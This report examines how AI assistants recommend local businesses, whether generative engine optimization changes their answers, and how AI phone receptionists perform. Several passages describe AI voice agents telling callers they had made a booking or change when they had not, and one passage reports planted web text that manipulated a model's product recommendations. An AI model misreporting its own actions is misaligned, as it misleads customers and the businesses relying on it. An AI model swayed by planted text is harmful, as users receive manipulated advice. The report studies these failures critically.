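Reviews and blog posts stay online after a restaurant shuts, so an assistant can still find and recommend it. Pitenin counted 93 recommendations of 14 permanently closed businesses. That is less than 1% of all mentions in the answers, but the count includes only closures Pitenin could confirm. It also leaves out smaller errors, such as old phone numbers and wrong opening hours, which are probably more common.

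OpenAI warns that search results can be outdated. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Gains Local Knowledge Panels* describes a ChatGPT search for its writer's own company that returned a picture of the building the company had occupied about 20 years earlier, at a different address.

A groomer could lose a customer this way even when the assistant recommends the shop. Keeping listings current, as Pie promises to do, is therefore useful even if it doesn't make a shop appear more often. Corrections may reach ChatGPT quickly. Search Engine Roundtable quoted one person who changed the web address on a Google Business Profile and saw ChatGPT update at once, though a single report doesn't show that this usually happens.

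### American restaurants

*Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* describes a much larger audit, closer to Pie's market. Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) asked five AI models about restaurants in 304 neighborhoods of Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco, posing as 320 imaginary users who differed in age, income, sex and whether they lived in the area or were visiting. In the main experiment, the models had no web access and had to name ten restaurants each time. That experiment and a second one on the same neighborhoods totaled nearly a million queries.

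On average, a model never named 94.2% of the food businesses within five kilometers of a neighborhood's center, no matter who was asking. This doesn't show that coverage is worse in American cities than in Bali, because the figure is an average for single models, while Pitenin's combines four assistants. The five-kilometer radius also raises the number. A restaurant four kilometers from the center of Boston's Back Bay counts as overlooked there if the model omits it from answers about Back Bay, even if the model names it in answers about the restaurant's own neighborhood.

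To test whether the models simply didn't know about most of the restaurants, Chen and colleagues gave each model a list of 100 real venues near each neighborhood and told it to choose ten. On average, a model still never chose 41.5% of the venues on a list for any of the 320 users. Random picks would have included almost every venue at least once. The five models also tended to ignore the same places. All five passed over 18.8% of the venues, compared with the 2% expected if their choices were unrelated.

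Leaving restaurants out is not necessarily a fault, since a food critic might recommend the same ten excellent restaurants out of the 100 to everyone. But the models' choices had little to do with how well customers rated the food. The number of Yelp reviews was about 14 times as strong as the Yelp rating at predicting whether a model would ever choose a restaurant. Pitenin found something similar in Bali, and Chen and colleagues have no obvious interest in selling review software.

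Web search did not broaden the answers. Chen and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna with and without web search in five cities. With search, the share of venues that never appeared in its answers rose in three cities and did not fall in the other two. They did not establish why, but a search for the best restaurants in a neighborhood may well return the same few popular lists every time.

The answers also varied with the user. Although the models chose from the same lists, customers spent more than twice as much per visit at the restaurants recommended to the highest-income users as at those recommended to the lowest-income users. Some of this is sensible personalization, but a gap remained when every user stated the same generous budget. If assistants treat nail salons the same way, a cheap salon could appear often in answers to students and almost never in answers to lawyers.

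### How often assistants make up a business

Chen and colleagues found that the models had an invention rate of 31.1%, while Pitenin found that only 0.08% of mentions were likely inventions. Most of the gap is probably because the two studies define and count inventions differently.

Chen and colleagues counted a restaurant as invented if its name matched nothing nearby in a 2024 database, which would include real restaurants that had opened since, changed their names or never been listed. Pitenin initially had a similar problem, with 19.7% of mentions matching nothing on the Bali list. Searching for each missing name showed that many belonged to real venues under a nickname, an old name or a different spelling. Only one name, which came up ten times, looked invented. But 12.1% of mentions remained unresolved, so the true share of invented mentions in Bali could be between 0.08% and about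 12%.

The two studies also count differently. Pitenin counted mentions, while Chen and colleagues counted distinct names. If a model recommends one real restaurant 99 times and an invented one once, the invented restaurant makes up half of the distinct names but only 1% of the mentions.

Web access explains some of the gap, since Pitenin's assistants could search the web and most of the models in the American study could not. But it is unlikely to explain most of it, because when Chen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Luna web search, its invention rate fell clearly in only two of the five cities.

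Chen and colleagues also checked the names against listings from 2026 and found that the neighborhoods with the highest rates of invented venues stayed much the same. This supports their map of where the problem is worst, but it doesn't show that the overall rate is right. When the models chose from lists of real venues, they made up almost none. An assistant that works from a good business database should therefore rarely invent a business.

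### Why the city matters

Chen and Koudas's October 2026 study covered more than restaurants. Its 300 questions spanned ten subjects, including home services, health care and cars (which includes car repair), and 100 of them asked for something nearby. They asked ChatGPT the questions with a stated location in each of 15 American cities and four abroad, and ran the full set twice.

Answers to "near me" questions named an average of 4.3 businesses, brands or products. Within the United States, 96% of these names appeared in only one of the 15 cities. This is mostly a good result, since a plumber in Boise can't help someone in Miami. It also means a local shop competes in these answers mainly with other businesses in its own city.

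Each answer names only a few businesses. If a city has 200 dog groomers and ChatGPT names four of them each time, the average groomer appears in 2% of answers. No marketing service can raise that average unless ChatGPT names more groomers per answer.

The results also suggest that a company such as Pie should measure its work in each client's own city. ChatGPT included the city's name in all its searches for nearby businesses, and 79% of its answers for American cities cited a page that named the city or state. Pie would therefore learn almost nothing about a salon in Houston from a check made in New York. Even a nearby city was a poor substitute, because answers for cities less than 1,000 kilometers apart differed about as much as answers for cities more than 3,000 kilometers apart.

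Gemini, by contrast, ignored the coordinates the researchers supplied and followed the country of the internet connection, without distinguishing New York from Los Angeles. But Chen and Koudas connected Gemini only to Google Search. Google says its Maps tool uses a person's coordinates for "near me" questions, so a Gemini app with that tool should give more local answers. ChatGPT's behavior may also depend on which version people use. The developer version ignored the internet connection in this study, but OpenAI says the consumer app uses it to estimate a person's location.

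### Popular brands and independent restaurants

If assistants favor businesses that people already write about, large chains might gain most. A November 2026 audit by Monaco and colleagues supports this. They collected 19,200 answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini and Perplexity to Italian shopping questions about sport, fashion and beauty, insurance and travel, and measured each brand's popularity by the number of Google searches for its name. The most popular fifth of brands received 1.4 to 2.8 times as many mentions and citations as the average brand.

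Web search did not reduce popular brands' advantage. A brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in about 0.9 more answers per 100, whether or not the assistant could search the web. Part of the reason may be that the model selects some brands before it sees any search results. In travel, GPT-5.5's first search included 45% of the most popular brands that its answers later mentioned, but only 7% of the least popular ones.

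Popular brands may also be better, so the researchers ran an experiment that changed only the names. They had four models rank five product pages, and altered the brand and product names on one page. That page ranked 0.44 places lower on average with invented names than with its real ones. When the substituted names came from real brands unrelated to the product, the more famous brand had no clear advantage over the less famous one. A new salon might therefore rank lower because its name is new to the model, but this experiment gives it less reason to fear a rival that is merely more famous.

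Chen and colleagues' simulation appears to suggest the opposite. They estimated that if people followed the models' recommendations for 10% of their restaurant visits, annual spending would rise by about $14,300 at the average independent restaurant and fall by about $42,400 at the average McDonald's.

The two findings are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Monaco and colleagues compared popular brands with less popular ones, whereas the simulation compared recommendations with where people eat. Suppose a burger chain gets 20% of a neighborhood's restaurant visits and 5% of its AI recommendations, while a small bistro gets 0.5% of the visits and 1% of the recommendations. The models name the chain five times as often as the bistro. But if a tenth of visits followed the recommendations, the chain's share of visits would fall to 18.5% and the bistro's would rise to 0.55%.

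Independents gain on average, but many of them lose visits. Under the simulation's formula, any restaurant that a model never names loses exactly 10% of its visits, so a café with 2,000 visits a month would lose 200. The independents that the models recommend would gain enough to raise the average.

The simulated losses for chains are probably too high. The simulation takes 10% of visits away from every restaurant before redistributing them, but someone who stops at McDonald's on the way to work is unlikely to ask ChatGPT where to eat. People more often need advice when they are somewhere new or want something special, and many of them would not have chosen fast food anyway.

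Neither study shows whether franchises or independent salons would gain in hairdressing, where Pie has both as customers. Monaco and colleagues studied national brands, but a Supercuts branch is also a local shop with its own reviews.

### From restaurants to groomers and salons

Most of the evidence about individual businesses comes from restaurants, which people write about unusually often. Bali's cafés appear in travel guides and on blogs, and the most cited website in Pitenin's study belonged to a beach club. Few people write guides to local repair shops, so an assistant asked about one may have to rely more on business listings and customer reviews. Those sources could matter more for Pie's customers than they did for the restaurants.

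Evidence on other trades is thin. In informal tests for Search Engine Land's *Google Ask Maps is moving from listings to recommendations*, Google's Ask Maps feature often described plumbers, electricians and heating firms by their honesty, their responsiveness and whether they tried a repair before suggesting a replacement. These details probably come from reviews, so the content of reviews may matter as well as their number. Pitenin planned to test whether reviews that matched a user's request helped a venue, but did not collect the necessary data.

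The models Pitenin audited, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, are also aging, and Google's documentation now lists Gemini 4 Argon. The American study gives some idea of how much newer models change the results. GPT-4o-mini never named 97.7% of nearby venues, compared with 91.1% for GPT-6 Luna. For Google's models, the share fell from 95.3% with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 90.4% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The newer models named roughly two to four times as many venues but still left out more than 90% of those nearby.

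## Whether a business can change what AI assistants say

Experiments since 2023 show that a business can change how an AI assistant uses its web page once the assistant has found it. There is much less evidence that a business can get found, which is the harder problem for most salons and groomers. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that changed real local listings at random and checked whether assistants then named those businesses more often. The evidence for a service such as Pie's AI Search therefore comes from tests with invented hotels, simulated search engines and pages that researchers supplied in advance.

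### The experiment behind the 40% figure

Sellers of GEO often promise a 40% gain in visibility. The number comes from *GEO* (2023), by Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues, the paper that named the practice. For each test question, they took the top five Google results, chose one page at random and had a language model rewrite it in nine ways. Some rewrites added quotations, statistics or citations. Others simplified the language, made the tone more authoritative or packed in keywords. They then gave all five pages to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which wrote an answer that cited them.

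The researchers measured how much of the answer came from each page. They counted the words in the sentences citing that page and gave earlier sentences more weight, so a word at the start of a ten-sentence answer counted about 2.5 times as much as one at the end. The five pages' shares added up to 100%. An unaltered page averaged 19.3%. Adding quotations raised the average to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%. Keyword stuffing, an old trick for ranking higher on Google, lowered the average from 19.3% to 17.7%.

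The model had already been given all of these pages, so a salon on the third page of Google's results would not have been in the experiment, however many quotations its website contained. The researchers also didn't measure clicks or sales. Most later work on GEO keeps the set of pages fixed in the same way, according to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026).

### When a page has to be found again

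*SAGEO Arena* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a rewritten page must compete again for a place in the search results. The researchers built a search engine over 171,003 web pages and gave it 2,700 questions. A keyword search picked candidate passages, a language model re-sorted them and kept the best ten, and GPT-5-mini wrote an answer from those. For each question, the researchers chose one page that had reached the final ten, rewrote its main text, put it back in the collection and ran the question again. They tried ten rewriting methods.

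| Stage | Original pages | Rewritten pages, average | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the top 20 of the keyword search | 58% | 53% | −9% |
| In the final ten after re-sorting | 100% | 84% | −16% |
| Cited in the answer | 50% | 47% | −6% |

The 16% loss looks worse than it is because Kim and colleagues used only pages that had already made the final ten. Those pages could drop out but could not newly enter, so even a trivial edit would have pushed a few out. The drop in citations is a fairer measure because a page could gain citations as well as lose them.

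Pages fell in the keyword search partly because the rewrites replaced the words people type. One rewrite changed "eating" to "alimentary routines". The average loss at that stage shrank from 9% to 2% with a search method that compares meanings instead of matching words. Commercial assistants may use either method or both, so the damage on ChatGPT could be smaller than in the table.

Rewriting only the page's labels, such as its title, headings and description, worked better. The share of pages in the top 20 rose from 58% to 71%, and citations rose from 50% to 52%. A salon could make such a change in a few minutes, for instance by retitling a page from "Welcome" to "Gel manicures in Astoria, Queens".

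Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, reviewed 45 studies and explained why a rewrite can succeed in one test and fail in another. An assistant has to search the web, find the page and then choose to cite it:

chance of a citation = chance of a search × chance of being found × chance of being cited once found

Suppose ChatGPT searches the web for 90% of questions about nail salons, finds a particular salon's page in 10% of those searches, and cites the page in 30% of the searches that find it. It would then cite the salon in 2.7% of its answers. If rewriting the page raised that 30% to 42%, a gain of 40%, ChatGPT would cite the salon in 3.8% of answers. But if the rewrite also lowered the chance of finding the page from 10% to 7%, it would cite the salon in only 2.6% of answers, slightly less than before.

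Martinez concluded that no technique in the 45 studies had a stable, lasting effect across platforms on whether assistants found a page or on what customers did afterward. In one benchmark, only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject produced a clear gain. The best-supported advice was that a page should address what the person asked and rank high in the search results the assistant uses for its answer.

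Evidence on website traffic is especially thin. Martinez describes a site whose visits from ChatGPT grew 5.7-fold after its owners optimized some of the pages. Visits to the other pages grew 3.5-fold over the same period because more people were using ChatGPT. After adjusting for that growth, the estimated effect of optimization was a 1.82-fold increase in visits, but a check using a made-up start date did not rule out chance. A GEO company that showed its client only the 5.7-fold figure would be taking credit for growth that came partly from ChatGPT's rising popularity.

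### Tests on newer assistants

Most of the models in the early experiments are now obsolete. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT with GPT-6, Gemini 3.6 and Grok in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*. They invented 80 brands and published six web pages for each, one original and five produced with different GEO methods. All six pages presented the same product, but their descriptions and reviews differed. The assistants opened all six and ranked them.

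CORE, a method that repeatedly revises text according to how models rank it, produced the top-ranked page 66% to 76% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. The effect is much larger than in the 2023 experiment, and it shows that current assistants are still easy to influence once they are reading a page.

But a salon couldn't honestly copy the method, because CORE rewrote customer reviews as well as product descriptions. The researchers also gave the assistants the pages' addresses, so the test doesn't show whether an assistant would have found the pages on its own. They tuned CORE's text using ChatGPT's rankings, and when Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked the same texts, it put CORE's version last on average and most often preferred the original. Pie says its product works on answers from both ChatGPT and Claude, but a change that helps a salon on one may hurt it on the other.

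Monaco and colleagues tested more modest rewrites as part of their study of brand names. They put the key information first, improved the fluency or made the tone more authoritative, and rejected any rewrite that added or removed a fact. Over 38,400 rankings of five pages, the rewrites moved a page up by an average of 0.02 places, with statistical uncertainty small enough to rule out a gain of more than 0.05. The results probably differ from CORE's because these rewrites could not make new claims. If so, polishing the prose on a salon's website does almost nothing for its ranking in AI search.

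### Ratings, reviews and prices

Facts about the business seem to matter more than wording. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) asked twelve AI models to choose among five invented hotels with randomly assigned ratings, prices and other features. Because nothing else differed systematically, the results show which features affected the models' choices.

| Change to the hotel | Effect on its chance of selection |
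|---|---|
| Rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.6 points |
| Rating of 4.3 instead of 3.9 | +10.1 points |
| 2,100 reviews instead of 45 | +8.3 points |
| 420 reviews instead of 45 | +2.3 points |
| Latest review 3 days old instead of 11 months | +1.6 points |
| Management replies to reviews | +0.1 points (no detectable effect) |
| $249 a night instead of $129 | −30.0 points |

The models chose from five hotels, so the average chance of being picked was 20%. The results therefore imply that they picked a hotel with a 3.9 rating about 6% of the time and one with a 4.7 rating about 38% of the time. Replying to reviews made no difference. MoeGo Ads includes tools for writing such replies, and the replies may still be worthwhile for the people who read them.

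The hotels, like the web pages in the GEO experiments, were already on the shortlist. For restaurants in Bali, Pitenin found that a higher rating was associated with being named first but not with being named at all. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) found a similar pattern in the United States by comparing restaurants that AI models recommended with a random sample from city inspection records. When the model could search the web, the median recommended restaurant had 2.9 times as many Google reviews as the median restaurant in the sample, but average ratings were only 0.11 stars higher.

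The restaurants in Google's own results had even more reviews, 4.8 times the typical number. The assistant may be reflecting the rankings of the search engines it relies on. If so, the ordinary work of ranking well on Google would also be the best way into AI answers, which is what Google tells marketers, according to PPC Land.

As with the Bali audit, these comparisons don't show that collecting more reviews would get a salon onto the shortlist. The hotel experiment does isolate the effect of reviews, though only among hotels already on the shortlist, and it suggests the effect is modest. Going from 45 to 420 reviews added 2.3 points, and an increase that large would take many salons years.

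### Coverage on other people's websites

AI assistants may rely more on what others write about a business than on what it writes about itself. *Generative Engine Optimization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared AI search with Google and found that AI search strongly favored independent sources, such as reviews and publications, over companies' own websites and social media, while Google's results were more balanced. In Yext's count, AI citations instead favored businesses' own websites and listings, but the two studies covered different questions.

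Even if assistants favor independent coverage, a salon that gets into a local newspaper's "best of" list won't necessarily start to appear in their answers. Martinez points out that the comparison by Chen, Wang and colleagues was observational and had industry support.

An assistant can also recognize a business without recommending it. Martinez cites a study of 112 startups in which ChatGPT recognized 99.4% of the products by name but mentioned them in only 3.3% of answers to general questions. If a salon owner asks ChatGPT about her salon and gets an accurate description, she has learned almost nothing about whether it will suggest the salon to a stranger.

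### What Pie says it does

Pie and Lightspeed describe work on profiles, content and listings that is meant to change what assistants read, so Pie is selling more than a tracking tool. The version inside MoeGo Ads appears only to track answers, so a groomer who buys it may learn that ChatGPT never mentions the shop but get no help changing that.

Without appearance rates from Pie, the best available guide to whether its work changes AI assistants' answers is the evidence on the tasks such a service might perform. The table ranks these tasks roughly from strongest evidence to weakest.

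| Task | Evidence | Likely value |
|---|---|---|
| Earn better ratings and more reviews | Baig and colleagues' experiment; Pitenin's and Ibrahim and Zaki's audits | Good once the business is on the shortlist, uncertain before that |
| State services, location and prices clearly | Kim and colleagues' experiment with page labels; Pitenin's audit | Moderate |
| Correct the listings | Old addresses and closed restaurants in AI answers | Good for accuracy, unknown for getting named |
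| Seek mentions on other websites | Chen, Wang and colleagues' comparison; Pitenin's audit | Plausible, but correlation only |
| Rewrite existing web pages | Kim and colleagues; Monaco and colleagues | Little or none, and it may backfire |
| Track answers | None needed | Changes nothing, but shows whether the other tasks worked |

Correlations between listings and AI recommendations need particular caution. In an early version of Pitenin's analysis, venues in the Foursquare database had 1.7 times the odds of being recommended. After Pitenin corrected errors in matching venue names, the odds ratio fell to 0.84, with no clear effect either way. A GEO company relying on the first result could have sold Foursquare listings without good evidence that they helped.

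Publishing prices doesn't always help, either. Pitenin found that restaurants with listed prices appeared more often, but the models in the hotel experiment were much less likely to choose expensive rooms. A salon that charges $90 for a manicure might do better to explain what the customer gets for it than to list the price alone when a competitor charges $35.

An owner can do most of these things without paying anyone. Pie can offer the time to do them regularly, which is worth something to a person who spends ten hours a day doing nails. The vague part of its offer is "content". A new page about a service that the salon's website never mentioned could help an assistant match the salon to a question, but another version of the same welcome text probably won't.

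### How many answers it takes to see a change

Suppose a salon appears in 5% of ChatGPT's answers and Pie doubles that to 10%. The owner would have trouble noticing the change. If she asked ChatGPT eight times afterward, there would still be a 43% chance that her salon never appeared.

A proper test needs enough answers to separate a real rise from luck. Statisticians usually accept a 5% risk of seeing a change that isn't there and ask for an 80% chance of detecting one that is. These two choices give the 1.96 and 0.842 in the standard formula for comparing percentages, where 0.075 is the average of the two rates:

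n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.075 × 0.925) + 0.842 × √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90)]² ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 435

The test therefore takes 435 answers before Pie starts work and another 435 afterward. Detecting a bigger improvement, such as a rise from 5% to 25%, would take only about 49 answers in each round.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, and Martinez warns that repeated answers to one question are not. Asking "Who does the best gel manicure in Astoria?" 435 times would give a precise result for that question but little information about pedicures. Spreading the checks over many questions is better, but answers to the same question still tend to resemble each other. With 15 answers per question and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the requirement grows by a factor of 1 + 14 × 0.1 = 2.4, to about 1,044 answers per round. Using the same questions in both rounds would reduce that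 number somewhat.

The cost is manageable for a company but not trivial for a salon. Ibrahim and Zaki paid $163 to put about 2,000 questions to a model with web search. At that rate, 870 answers from one assistant would cost about $70. Pie could spread the questions across several hundred customers, collecting ten answers for each customer per round. It would then learn whether AI Search works on average, though no single owner would learn much about her own shop.

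A comparison group matters as much as the number of answers. If OpenAI released a new model between the two rounds that listed six salons per answer instead of four, every salon's appearance rate would rise. Starting salons at different times in random order, as in the test MoeGo could run with its waiting list, would separate that rise from Pie's effect.

Owners should also ask which answers a tracking tool counts. In one study that Martinez reviewed, ChatGPT gave 57.8% of its answers without searching the web. If a salon appears in 42 of 1,000 answers, all among the 422 that used a search, its appearance rate is 4.2%, but a dashboard that leaves out the other 578 would show 10%. The gap should be smaller for "near me" questions, because ChatGPT nearly always searches the web for those when it knows the city.

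### When every salon in town buys the service

An assistant that names four salons has no room for a fifth. Suppose a town has 50 nail salons and ChatGPT names four in each answer, so the average salon appears 8% of the time. Suppose also that AI Search makes a salon twice as likely to be named as an otherwise identical one without it, which is generous given the evidence. The benefit then depends on how many rivals buy it too:

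| Salons that buy | Appearance rate with the service | Appearance rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.7% | 7.8% |
| 25 | 10.7% | 5.3% |
| 49 | 8.1% | 4.0% |
| 50 | 8.0% | – |

The first salon to buy nearly doubles its appearance rate from 8%. Once all 50 have bought, each is back at 8% and paying a monthly fee. If one salon cancels, its rate drops to 4%, so none can comfortably stop. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Monaco and colleagues use the term for GEO.

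Experiments support the idea that a business can change what AI assistants say. When Aggarwal and colleagues added citations to all five of an answer's source pages at once, the page that Google ranked fifth more than doubled its share of the answer, while the top page lost 30% of its share. Because the shares total 100%, the pages could not all gain. In later tests that Martinez reviewed, the gains shrank as more pages adopted the same methods.

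The 2023 result is somewhat encouraging for small firms because the lower-ranked pages gained the most. Customers may benefit too. If all 50 salons list their services properly, someone who wants acrylic nails removed is more likely to hear about a salon that does it, even though the average appearance rate stays the same. Correct opening hours also help customers, no matter how many competitors list theirs.

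The number of nearby salons already using Pie matters a good deal to an owner deciding whether to buy it. Early results from a town with one customer would overstate what the fiftieth customer there can expect. Pie's plan to sell through Tekmetric and MoeGo makes it more likely that many competing shops will use the service, because they will all get the same offer.

### Where promotion becomes deception

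Honest and dishonest GEO both work by changing the text that an assistant reads. Martinez suggests judging a rewrite by whether its facts remain true, its evidence is real, it contains no hidden commands to the model and it is open about its commercial purpose. For example, a rewrite that adds a salon's real prices easily meets these criteria.

Adding statistics is riskier. Kong and colleagues used software to check the numbers in their rewritten product descriptions against the specifications, and it flagged all 80 of the descriptions that a model had rewritten to include statistics. The model had been told to add numbers and had few real ones to use. Similarly, a salon that asks a chatbot to make its website more convincing could end up advertising an invented statistic, such as that 94% of its clients return within a month.

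Some manipulation targets the model directly. In one set of attacks that Martinez describes, researchers raised a fictitious camera's recommendation rate from 34% to 59% by planting text on web pages. AI companies have changed their systems since then, but the CORE results suggest that text written mainly for assistants can still influence their answers.

Local businesses are probably most tempted by fake reviews, since a high rating helped shortlisted businesses more than anything else Baig and colleagues tested in the hotel experiment. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 bans reviews by people who don't exist or never used the business, including reviews written by AI. It also bans paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive. A salon that buys fake reviews through a marketing company can be liable if it knew, or should have known,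 that they were fake. Asking every customer for an honest review is still legal.

The same rule prohibits a business from passing off a review site it controls as independent. This matters for GEO because assistants seem to favor outside sources. A salon owner who secretly ran a website called "Best Nails in Boise" and ranked her own shop first would be exploiting that preference and probably breaking the rule.

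Larger companies already spend substantial sums to shape what ChatGPT and other assistants say about them, according to PPC Land's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. They place statements about a brand's authority on several websites and use superlatives that the systems tend to pick up. This is not necessarily illegal, but a reader who sees "the leading salon in Idaho" in an answer cannot tell that the salon paid someone to write it.

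Aggressive tactics can also backfire. According to PPC Land, Lily Ray of the marketing agency Amsive warned that a site that Google penalizes may disappear from AI answers too, because assistants draw on the same search results. The press coverage of Pie reports no such tactics. But Pie creates content for its customers, and a salon owner should read hers before it goes online, since she will have to answer for any false claims.

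## Answering a small firm's phone with AI

A salon with someone free to answer the phone has little need for Pie's phone service, Front Desk, so the service competes mostly with voicemail, which is easy to beat. Voice agents now hold fluent conversations, but in tests they often tell callers they have made a change when they haven't. Pie has not published how often Front Desk gets a booking right.

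### What Pie has disclosed

Front Desk answers customers' questions and books appointments at any hour, according to SiliconANGLE. Lightspeed Venture Partners says Pie books the appointment right away and runs inside software the business already uses. If so, Front Desk must be able to add appointments to at least some shops' calendars, though Pie hasn't said which ones. The launch coverage doesn't mention a price, the AI model behind the service, or what happens when a caller asks for a person. The steps below describe voice agents in general, and Front Desk may differ in the details.

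### From the first ring to the booking

A salon can usually keep its phone number and have the phone company forward either every call or only unanswered ones to the AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Call Center Operations in a High-Volume Neurology Practice* (Espinosa, Espinosa and Espinosa, 2026) describes a Florida practice that forwarded all its calls through AT&T. A nail salon might prefer to give its staff the first few rings to answer.

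*VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two designs for an AI agent that answers calls. A chained system uses one model to transcribe the caller, a language model to decide what to do, and a third model to read the reply aloud. A speech-to-speech system is built around a single model that takes in and produces sound. It can respond faster and pick up on a hesitant tone that a transcript would lose. The parts of a chained system are easier to replace, and its transcript makes mistakes easier to trace.

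Either way, the model works from written instructions about the business. The neurology practice supplied 21 entries on topics such as accepted insurance and fax numbers. A salon would list its opening hours, prices, how long each service takes and rules such as "no acrylics after 6 p.m." If a caller asks about something the instructions don't cover, the agent should offer to take a message, but language models sometimes make up an answer instead.

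The model can access the calendar only through the booking software. It sends a request, such as a search for free 45-minute slots on Friday afternoon, and receives a list of times. After the caller chooses, the agent should read back the service, day and time, wait for a yes, and send a second request that creates the appointment. Many systems then text a confirmation. If the caller asks for something the agent isn't allowed to give, such as a refund, it should transfer the call or take a message.

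Some newer systems can listen while talking, so a caller can interrupt. *μ-Bench* (2026) lists GPT-Realtime-2, Gemini 3.8 Live and Grok Voice 3.0 among them.

### A caller changes the time

Suppose a customer phones a nail salon on a busy Saturday and asks for a gel manicure on Friday at 2:00. The agent checks the calendar, finds the slot free and offers it. "Yes," the customer says, "oh wait, I work until three. Could you do 3:30?" A good agent checks that 3:30 is free, reads the new time back, and creates one appointment after she agrees.

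The booking can go wrong in several ways:

- The agent treats her "yes" as final and books 2:00. It then books 3:30 without canceling the earlier appointment, so a technician sits idle on Friday afternoon.
- The agent takes "three" for the time she wants and books 3:00, when she is still leaving work.
- Someone else books 3:30 online between the agent's check and its booking. The software has to refuse the second booking, and the agent has to notice the refusal.
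- The agent tells her she is all set for 3:30 but never sends the request. She arrives to find that nobody expects her.

Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) examined that last error in *τ-Voice*, in a simulated call where an agent told a customer it had updated a shipping address when it had changed nothing. Real callers change their minds often enough that one test, *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026), is built around it. Its simulated callers withdraw, add or reorder requests while the agent is still working.

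The text message can catch some of these errors, but only if the software writes it from the calendar. A message based on what the agent said would repeat the mistake. A text that reads "Friday, 3:00" gives the customer a chance to object, and if no text arrives, she has some reason to call back.

### How often voice agents finish the job

Researchers usually test a voice agent by having a simulated customer call it, then checking whether it gave the right information and made the right changes. Ray and colleagues gave voice systems from OpenAI, Google and xAI 278 tasks from retail, airline and telecom customer service. The systems completed 31% to 51% of the tasks with clear audio and American accents, and 26% to 38% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions. GPT-5 completed 85% of the same tasks by text. Most of the researchers work at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service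 agents.

Identity checks caused much of the trouble. The agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out, and then couldn't open the account. A nail salon needs much less information. A first name is usually enough, and the phone network often supplies the caller's number.

Meyer and colleagues, who work for Veris AI, have run two larger tests on the company's simulation platform. The first, published in July 2026, covered eleven systems that answered calls about bank cards. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), a harder sequel, followed in September. It covered fourteen systems, and each customer made two to four requests about their electricity bills.

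| Test | Calls | Systems | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues, clear audio | Retail, airline, telecom | 3 | 31–51% |
| Ray and colleagues, realistic audio | Retail, airline, telecom | 3 | 26–38% |
| Meyer and colleagues, July | Bank cards | 11 | 43–71% |
| Meyer and colleagues, September | Electricity bills, 2–4 requests | 14 | 17–45% |

The September scores are lower partly because Meyer and colleagues deliberately chose difficult combinations of requests. While preparing the test, they ran a trial agent on 112 calls with a single request, and it completed 94 of them, or 84%. A call to book one manicure is more like those calls and is simpler than most billing questions, so a good agent may well do better than 84%. However, none of these tests included a salon or a groomer.

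Each extra request in a call gives the agent another chance to make a mistake. A pet owner might want to book two dogs, ask about a vaccine rule and move an older appointment, all in the same call. In the September test, the completion rate fell from 56% for calls with two requests to 35% with three and 24% with four, though the calls also differed in other ways. When a caller moved on to something else, agents sometimes lost a change she had already confirmed.

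The simulated callers also often misjudged whether a call had succeeded. In 54% of the 2,072 calls they judged successful, the agent had failed at least one requirement. An owner who relies on satisfaction scores could miss most of the problems. Listening to a sample of recordings and comparing each with the calendar is a better check. Test calls help too, but 20 perfect ones would still be consistent with an error rate of up to about 14%.

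The evidence doesn't settle which design is better. A chained system called Pipecat came first in July with 71% and last in September with 17%. The four best systems in September were all speech-to-speech, but most of the others used GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model from April 2025, so the comparison is partly between new models and an old one. Six systems that used GPT-4.1 mini ranged from 17% to 36%, so how a company builds and sets up its agent matters a good deal. Knowing which model Front Desk uses would not be enough to predict its results.

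In September, the three leading systems cost about 20 cents a call, before phone charges and hosting. A salon booking should be shorter and cheaper than a call about several billing problems. At 20 cents a call, 300 calls a month would cost a company like Pie no more than about $60 in AI processing.

### Voice agents on real phones

Companies that run voice agents mostly report how many calls the agents handle. Yelp Host, Yelp's agent for restaurants, has taken more than 1 million calls, according to PPC Land, but that total doesn't show how many callers got a table. Its call volume has grown by an average of 38% a month since launch, and it now connects to OpenTable's reservation system.

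Beside sells an AI receptionist to hairdressers, contractors and other small firms, which makes it one of Front Desk's closest rivals. Its agent can ask a new hair client what style she wants, book her and text a confirmation. Nolan (2025), in *Beside, an AI voice startup, raises $32 million*, reported that Beside had more than 20,000 paying customers, $4 million in annual recurring revenue and millions of calls a month. That works out to at most $200 a year per customer on average, or about $17 a month. With a rival at that price, Pie would find it hard to charge much for phone answering alone.

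Larger companies are also in this market. In July, Zoom opened its AI receptionist to businesses on any phone system (Hale, 2026, *Zoom will let you add a fully AI receptionist at work*). Google launched CallJoy, a phone agent for small businesses, in 2019. Chained systems already do routine work at scale. *Beyond IVR*, a January 2026 paper on customer-support agents, describes technology that handles more than 6,000 contact-center calls a day.

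High call volumes suggest that customers find these services good enough to keep, but an owner who pays $17 a month may not check closely how well the service handles calls.

Espinosa and colleagues provide a more detailed record, though from a medical office. Their practice used Freed Front Desk, a product unrelated to Pie's despite the name. They compared the 90 days before the practice started using it in March 2026 with the 86 days after. The backlog of unresolved messages fell from more than 500 to fewer than 10, and the share of inquiries that staff resolved the same day rose from under 50% to over 90%.

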